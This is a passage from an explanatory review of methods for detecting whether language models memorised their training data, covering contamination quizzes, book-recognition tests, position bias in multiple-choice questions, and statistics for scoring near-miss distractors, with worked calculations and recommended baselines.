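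Samuel and colleagues also noted that GPT-4 had been free to change names and numbers, which could help a model spot the altered versions. They repeated the quiz after forbidding such changes and removing the "none" option. Across eight datasets, GPT-4 scored 57% to 83%, Claude 3 scored 29% to 91% and Llama 3 scored 38% to 85%, compared with 25% for guessing. They suspect these scores are inflated because the models recognised which texts had been altered.

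The best evidence for this objection comes from Nik Khah's *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026). The developers of OLMo 2, a family of open models, publish their training data, so Nik Khah could count how many times each sentence he tested appeared in it. He took 92 sentences from the middle of six famous novels and replaced one word in each with a near-synonym, such as "rather a week" for Jane Austen's "quite a week". He checked that none of the altered sentences appeared in the data, so they were true near misses.

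The models gave the original sentence a higher probability than the altered one in 92% to 100% of pairs. On average, the original's tokens were about 1.5 times as probable as those of the altered sentence. Over a sentence of 15 tokens, that would make the original more than 400 times as probable.

Allowing for noise, this preference was about as strong for sentences with fewer than ten copies in the training data as for those with hundreds. If it came from memory, it should have been stronger for sentences with more copies, so Nik Khah concludes that the models were responding to the author's better choice of word. The preference grew clearly with model size, as would be expected from memory, only for twelve famous lines, most of which had around a thousand copies or more.

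Comparing the options can also reveal the original. In the hotel example, two of the four texts contain "announced" and two contain "investing", but only the original contains both. Every replacement appears in just one text, so the original has the most in common with the other options.

The controlled test partly answers both objections. The unseen originals had the same advantages, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 almost never chose them when the models had seen none of the texts. However, these originals were in positions the models rarely chose, which could have hidden a mild preference for them. The 17% in the half-seen quizzes is also a reason for doubt. The test didn't include GPT-4, which wrote the synonym versions and may be better at spotting both clues.

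A stronger control is to give a model the same quiz before and after training. Any preference for better writing should affect both scores, so an increase would have to come from the training. Samuel and colleagues did this with Llama 2, but replaced the datasets' answers with step-by-step solutions, as developers often do when they train models to follow instructions. The quiz scores barely reflected what the model had seen:

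| Dataset | Share used in training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU test set | 100% | 29% | 33% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100% | 33% | 38% |
| GSM8K training set | 25% | 60% | 37% |
| ARC test set | 0% | 25% | 31% |

The questions had kept their original wording, so it is surprising that the model didn't recognise more of them. One possible reason is that this kind of training often adjusts a model only to predict the answers better. If so, Llama 2 would have learned little about the questions' wording. The quiz may therefore work well when a model has learned to predict a whole text, as in Golchin and Surdeanu's test, but miss other kinds of contamination.

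### Are older books a fair comparison?

DE-COP accounts for a general preference for original wording by comparing older books with new ones, since that preference should raise the scores of both. But the comparison is fair only if the originals are equally easy to spot in both groups. If Claude tends to modernise old-fashioned prose when paraphrasing, an older original will stand out more from its paraphrases than a recent one.

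Nik Khah used the probability that a small model gave each sentence to separate twelve famous lines from other sentences. The AUC was 0.83 when the other sentences were altered versions of famous lines, and 0.94 when they were newly written modern prose. With only twelve lines, this increase is uncertain, but it suggests that using comparison texts in a different style can noticeably raise the AUC.

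The controlled test avoids this problem for the Data Contamination Quiz because the seen and unseen texts came from the same datasets. It doesn't resolve the problem for DE-COP, which used different material. A similar test for books would involve training a model on a randomly chosen half of a set of books and using the other half for comparison.

Duarte and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the older books in their study were best-sellers, which people quote and discuss all over the internet. A model could therefore have learned some of the books' wording even if the company never trained it on the books themselves.

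Claude 2.1 also had a higher AUC when Claude 2 wrote the paraphrases (0.95) than when ChatGPT did (0.88). Duarte and colleagues suggest that a model may be slightly better at recognising text it has written itself, which would help it reject the paraphrases. But this should help with new books as well as old ones, so it doesn't fully explain why the two groups became easier to separate. ChatGPT's paraphrases may simply have been harder to reject.

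In the controlled test, Llama 2 did about as well as GPT-3.5 even though GPT-4 had written the altered versions. This suggests that a model doesn't need to belong to the same family as the one that wrote the altered versions to do well.

The paraphrases had more basic faults too. Szczecina, Gaffori and Li (2025), in *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models*, found error messages, empty entries and half-finished sentences in DE-COP's dataset. Some paraphrases were only 20% as long as the original, and others were 250% as long.

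Even an example that Duarte and colleagues print in full, from the first Harry Potter book, has such clues. The original has 119 words, while the paraphrases have 94, 84 and 84. The original also spells out "eleven" and "ten", which all three paraphrases write as numerals. A model could use either difference to pick the odd one out. If these clues are equally common for old and new books, comparing the two groups should remove most of their effect. Otherwise, the clues could make one group look more familiar to the model than the other.

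Szczecina and colleagues made the lengths more similar, filtered out invalid text and added a fourth paraphrase, which lowers the chance level from 25% to 20%. They say these changes improve accuracy but give no detection scores to show by how much. The controlled test can't settle the question of length either, because replacing words with synonyms changes length much less than rewriting a paragraph does.

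### Why single passages are harder

DE-COP's high AUC was for whole books. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues tested the method on single passages in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025). On three sets of Wikipedia passages, its AUC was close to chance, between 0.43 and 0.56, for every model they tested, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It did much better on 512-word book extracts, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.85 for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

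Averaging over many passages can turn a weak signal into a strong one. Suppose passage scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, and the passages in a book are independent. With n passages per book, the two AUCs are then related by

Φ⁻¹(AUC for books) = √n × Φ⁻¹(AUC for passages)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. With 34 passages per book, an AUC of 0.60 for passages becomes about 0.93 for books. DE-COP could therefore separate books well even if its result for any one passage was unreliable. But averaging also strengthens any small, consistent difference in style between old and new books, so a high AUC for books doesn't show where the signal comes from. Passages from the same book also tend to be alike, which makes averaging less effective than the formula suggests.

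The controlled test shows that a model can recognise individual texts. In the half-seen quizzes, the two models chose 70% to 88% of the originals they had seen. But they had just gone through those texts three times, whereas a model may see an ordinary web page only once, among billions of others.

Nik Khah looked for traces of exposure under more ordinary conditions. He ran 747 sentences from novels through OLMo 2 and Pythia, two models of similar size trained on different data. For each sentence, he checked whether the model trained on more copies of it also predicted it more easily. Comparing the models on the same sentence should mostly cancel out the effect of its general fluency. The correlation between extra copies and difficulty was only −0.08. The effect of exposure may therefore be too weak to detect in a single ordinary sentence, at least in models of this size.

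Hallinan and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't use options. They give the model the first half of a passage, have it write 50 or 100 continuations and measure how much these overlap with the real second half. On one of the Wikipedia sets, this gave an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4, compared with 0.56 for DE-COP. But the old and new passages in that set were about different topics. When Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same articles, the AUC of their method fell to 0.57, which suggests that much of its earlier success came from the difference in topics.

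### Newer tests

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss used DE-COP on 34 copyrighted books from O'Reilly Media, which O'Reilly founded. GPT-4o recognised paywalled passages with an AUC of 0.82. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised publicly available samples better than paywalled ones, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini showed no sign of recognising the books.

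A general preference for human writing should affect public and paywalled text from the same publisher about equally, so it doesn't easily explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo recognized the public samples better. It could still contribute to GPT-4o's higher scores, because a more capable model may be better at spotting paraphrases.

Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues (*CRESOWLVE*, 2026) gave a version of the Data Contamination Quiz to a much newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had built a test from puzzles on a Russian quiz show, and Gemini did better on the original Russian than on an English translation. To check whether Gemini had been trained on the puzzles, they gave it the quiz on the 580 it had solved only in Russian.

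In the first quiz, which offered three synonym versions and "none of the above", Gemini chose position B 10% of the time and C 8%. When the original was in one of those positions, Gemini chose it 72% to 74% of the time in three attempts. Ismayilzada and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected from guessing, but the 8% to 10% from the first quiz is a better baseline, and the increase over it is larger.

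They conclude that Gemini had probably seen the puzzles, which is plausible because a public database contains them. But they report no results for puzzles it could not have seen, so some or all of the increase could come from a preference for the original wording or from convergence. The show is still airing, so researchers could use puzzles written after Gemini's training as a control. The 73% average also doesn't show how much of the whole test Gemini had seen, since the 580 puzzles were ones on which it had done unusually well in Russian.

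### Supplying a missing word

Another way to avoid clues in altered versions is to hide a word and ask the model to supply it. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, did this with words that are hard to guess from context. In one passage, a woman lies back with her head on soft "loam", where most people would probably guess something like "grass" or "pillow". They found such words by using a small, older model to compute how unlikely each word was.

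Ravichander and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if a model correctly supplied at least two of its surprising words. They tested the method on extracts from popular books, which they assumed the models had memorised, and from books published in 2023. About 82% of the passages it flagged for GPT-4 came from the popular books. When they instead tested for memorisation by having GPT-4 continue each passage from its first 50 words, 57% of the flagged passages came from the popular books, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

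The method misses many passages, however. Depending on how the researchers chose the words, it flagged 62% to 75% of the popular extracts for GPT-4 but only 11% to 47% for GPT-3.5. It also compares popular books with new ones, so it can't show whether a model learned a line from the book itself or from quotations online.

All these tests depend on exact wording, so a developer can weaken them by paraphrasing texts before training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) trained models on paraphrased data and found that tests for whether a text had been in the training data became much less accurate, although the models' internal representations of the texts' meaning stayed stable. A model that fails to recognise a book's exact wording may therefore still have learned from a rewritten copy.

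## How is such a test checked and scored?

In the Data Contamination Quiz, Golchin and Surdeanu first measured position bias so they could allow for it. A test writer who ignores this bias may conclude that a model remembers an answer when it only prefers that answer's letter. Near misses probably make the problem worse, since a model that can't tell two options apart has little basis other than position for choosing between them.

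### Position bias in recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same MMLU questions four times, with the key always at A, then always at B, C or D. For the other languages, they used translations of a sample of the questions. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy at its best and worst positions:

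| Model | English, answer only | English, reasoning first | Chinese, reasoning first | Arabic, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

Reasoning and larger size generally reduced the bias, but a model that is steady in English may not be steady in another language. Answered examples in the prompt can also add bias. With five examples, the gap for Qwen3 1.7B grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

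Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length before answering are almost immune to position bias. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, similarly found no significant change in accuracy for any of eight reasoning models after shuffling the options in 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. But six of the models scored 93% or more, and a model that can identify the right answer doesn't have to choose by position. The bias could still appear when near misses are hard for a model to rule out.

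The other two models were much smaller and scored 57% and 63%. Shuffling the options changed whether they were right on 25% to 30% of the questions, although they showed no preference for any letter. Even when the order stayed the same, they gave the same answer all five times on only 35% to 45% of questions. A tester should therefore repeat some questions without shuffling the options, to find out how much of the change comes from the order.

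### Shuffling, voting and stricter scoring

The easiest remedy for position bias is to shuffle the options so that the key appears equally often at each letter. A model that always answers A will then score 25% on four-option questions. Shuffling is especially important when a model writes the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Gemini models tended to put the key at B or C.

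Shuffling the options once doesn't show which answers depend on their order. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions through every position. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about equally accurate wherever the correct answer appeared, yet it changed its choice at least once on 23% of the questions. GPT-4.1 mini did so on 20% and Llama 3.1 8B on 55%.

Once a model has answered in several orders, the tester can average the results or count a question only if the model is right in most or all of them. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, point out that an average of 50% is ambiguous. The model may be right in every order on half of the questions, or in half of the orders on every question. The stricter rules separate these cases, as a calculation for four orders shows:

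| Test-taker | Average | Right in at least three orders | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Picks at random between the key and one near miss | 50% | 31% | 6% |
| Knows half the answers and guesses the rest | 62.5% | 52.5% | 50.2% |

Rotation has a flaw that matters for near misses. Suppose a model can't tell the key (K) from the transposed option (T) and always picks whichever comes first. If the order is K T S O, where S is the substituted option and O the omitted one, K comes before T in three of the four rotations, so the model will pass a rule that requires three correct answers even though it doesn't know the order of the steps.

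Two orders and their reverses avoid this with the same number of runs. In K T S O, T O K S, O S T K and S K O T, every option appears once in each position and comes before every other option in exactly two orders, so the same model is right only twice.

| Method, for four-option questions | Calls per question | Calls for 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle once | 1 | 200 |
| Majority vote over three orders | 3 | 600 |
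| Four orders, with any scoring rule | 4 | 800 |
| All possible orders | 24 | 4,800 |

Trying all 24 orders of four options is rarely worth the extra computation. Goliakova and colleagues tested ten small models and found that the share of questions answered correctly in every rotation closely tracked how often answers changed across all orders. Two orders were too few for some of their measures. *PEARL* (2026), a test of video understanding, uses the strictest rule, giving credit only if a model answers correctly with the key in each of the four positions.

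Scores can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, made 26 variants of each five-option medical question. GPT-4o scored 85% on the original questions. It got more than half of the variants right for 91% of the questions, and all of them right for 73%. MedLlama3, a medical model, fell from 74% on the originals to 18% when it had to get every variant right. These figures don't measure position bias alone, because many variants had only two or three options and some added "none of the above".

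A majority vote changes the model's answer instead of setting a higher standard for it. The system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D too often, and voting over three option orders raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, a difference of four answers out of 50. In Hanna and Feng's larger test, voting over four rotations added only 0.3 to 2.8 points when the models answered without reasoning. Voting is useful for getting the best answer, but it can hide the inconsistency that a memory test is meant to detect.

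Nowak and colleagues used dashes instead of letters, which requires only one call. They report that their method cut the variation between positions to about a third for 3% more computing time. The method doesn't show which individual answers are unstable.

Software also has to find the chosen option in the model's reply. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, found that a set of text-matching rules missed the answer in about 8% of replies when eight small models reasoned first. The rules missed less than 1% when the models were not asked to reason and were given a fixed answer format. Unreadable replies are not evidence of a failure of memory, so a tester should count them separately.

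### What item statistics measure

Schools and exam boards check each question, or item, by looking at how people answered it. The simplest statistic is the share who answered correctly. *Item analysis*, a study of exam questions, classes an item as easy if at least 78% of people answer it correctly and difficult if fewer than 25% do.

Another statistic is the correlation between getting the item right and the score on the test as a whole. Testers often leave the item itself out of the total, so that it isn't partly correlated with itself. The formula is

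r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ and M₀ are the average scores on the other items of people who got this one right and wrong, s is the standard deviation of everyone's scores, and p is the share who were right. If 60% were right, the two averages are 70 and 60, and s is 10, then r is 0.49.

A negative correlation between scores on an item and scores on the whole test means that stronger test-takers did worse on that item, often because the key is wrong. This check is useful for near misses because the people who know the subject best will reject a slightly flawed key if a distractor is more accurate.

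Testers check each distractor too. In *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009) counted a distractor as functioning if at least 5% of students chose it and it attracted more of the bottom 27% of students than of the top 27%. Only 52% of 1,542 distractors in nursing exams met both criteria, and 10% were not chosen by any student. Items with more functioning distractors correlated more strongly with the total score.

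The 5% rule is hard for distractors to meet on easy questions. If 94% of people answer correctly, only 6% are left to choose distractors, so at most one distractor can reach 5%. In the medical exams described in *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations*, 68% of distractors fell below 5%, but only 32% fell below 1%. *Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment* uses a threshold that depends on the difficulty of the question.

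### When the test-takers are a few similar models

These statistics need many test-takers who differ in ability. With five models, a distractor chosen by only one has been chosen by 20%, so the 5% rule is uninformative. A correlation of 0.5 between an item and the total score would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.7 to almost 1. If all five models give the same answer to an item, the correlation can't be calculated.

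Running one model many times doesn't solve this, because when the larger models in Ku's study got a question wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. Telling a model to act like a weaker student doesn't help much either. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 42 models answer 793 English reading questions, both normally and in the role of a weak, average or strong student. The correlations from the models' answers agreed only weakly with those from real students (0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most of that agreement came from differences between the models, not from the roles.

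A large and varied set of models can still help find bad questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found MMLU questions on which some generally strong models did worse than weak ones. Such questions are worth rechecking, but a low correlation between an item and the total score doesn't prove the item is faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the method assumes a test measures one ability, and that very easy or hard items can't have a high correlation. If total scores are normally distributed, the maximum is about 0.80 for an item that half the test-takers get right and 0.47 for one that 95% get right.

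A near-miss test may well measure two abilities, knowing the parts and knowing their order. A good question about order could then correlate weakly with a total score that mostly reflects knowledge of the parts.

With only one or a few models, judging each kind of distractor across the whole test works better than judging each distractor separately. A model that answers 200 questions, each with a transposed option, has 200 chances to choose one.

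### Scoring the errors

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, each with one wrong option made by transposition, one by omission and one by substitution. It gets 80 wrong, choosing the transposition 52 times, the omission 18 times and the substitution 10 times. If its errors were spread evenly, it would choose each kind about 26.7 times.

The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from an even spread. For each kind, the tester squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds the results:

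(52 − 26.7)² / 26.7 + (18 − 26.7)² / 26.7 + (10 − 26.7)² / 26.7 ≈ 37.3

The statistic has two degrees of freedom because the total and any two of the counts determine the third. If each kind were equally likely to be chosen, the statistic would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time and reach 37.3 or higher about once in 125 million tests.

The pattern suggests that the model often knows the parts without their order. The four levels of knowledge used earlier for the Zoom procedure give an estimate of how often. Only someone who knows nothing but the topic should choose a substituted option, and will do so a quarter of the time, so 10 such errors imply 40 questions at that level. Working through the other errors in the same way gives:

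| What the model knows | Questions | Right | Transposed | Omitted | Substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step in order | 68 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The full set of steps, but not their order | 68 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Which steps belong, but not their order or number | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the topic | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 52 | 18 | 10 |

On this estimate, the model recalls 68 procedures exactly, or 34%. The chance-adjusted score is higher, at 0.47 (about 93 procedures), because it is calculated as if every guess were among all four options. Subtracting the 52 transposed errors from the 120 correct answers is a quicker way to get 68. This works because a model that can't recall the order is as likely to choose the transposed option as the key. The 95% interval is wide, from about 44 to 92. The estimate assumes that the model either recalls the order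 or guesses at random between the two orders, so even a slight tendency to favor the correct order would make it too high.

These calculations should use one answer per question. Counting the answers from all four orders would turn 80 errors into about 320 and make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

*Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (Diener, Frick and Kriek, 2026) proposes a measure of how concentrated a class's errors are on a single question. It converts the spread of wrong answers into an equivalent number of equally popular distractors. By this measure, the errors above are as varied as if the model had chosen evenly among 2.4 kinds of distractor instead of 3. On seven physics questions where students' errors were highly concentrated, 55% to 89% of the wrong answers matched a misconception documented in earlier research. Diener and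 colleagues also warn that an even spread doesn't prove guessing, because several distractors may be equally tempting for different reasons.

Errors may also be uneven for reasons unrelated to memory. The transposed options may be better written, or the length or wording of the other options may make the model less likely to choose them.

The control here is again a set of invented procedures, with options written by the same rules. Suppose the model gets 150 of 200 such questions wrong, as expected from guessing, but chooses the transposed option 75 times, the omitted one 38 times and the substituted one 37 times. Evidently the model chooses transposed options more often even when it has no answer to remember. Comparing these counts with the original 52, 18 and 10 gives a chi-square of 6.1, barely above the 6.0 that researchers usually require. Most of the apparent evidence about memory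 would then be explained by how the options were written.

### Baselines to report

A score of 60% on a near-miss test means little without other scores for comparison. One useful comparison is the score from a choices-only run, which should use the same option orders and answer format as the main test.

The model's score on the invented procedures is another baseline. If it scores 35% on them instead of the 25% expected from guessing, then clues, reasoning or a preference for natural wording must account for the extra 10 points or so. Replacing 1/N with 35% in the formula for the chance-adjusted score lowers the result from 0.47 to 0.38.

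Real material that appeared after a model's training can serve the same purpose. Ku used a law school test from April 2025, which none of the models could have seen. The larger models' scores on it were within 3 points of their scores on ten older tests, which suggests that they hadn't memorised the older ones. But the comparison is imprecise because the new test had only 77 questions. The new material also has to be as difficult and as guessable as the old.

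The third baseline is the same set of questions without options, and its score again depends heavily on the grading method. When GPT-4.1 mini answered MMLU questions without being given the options, Hanna and Feng scored it at 82% by having the model match its answer to an option afterward, but at only 47% by using software that compared wording and meaning. Reordering the options changed which one the model picked for the same written answer on 13% of questions, so its matching wasn't purely mechanical. A grader without access to the options is safer for a near-miss test.

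The main test has 200 questions, each asked with its options in four orders, so it takes 800 calls. The choices-only run and a set of 200 invented questions take 800 each, and the version without options takes 200, for a total of 2,600.
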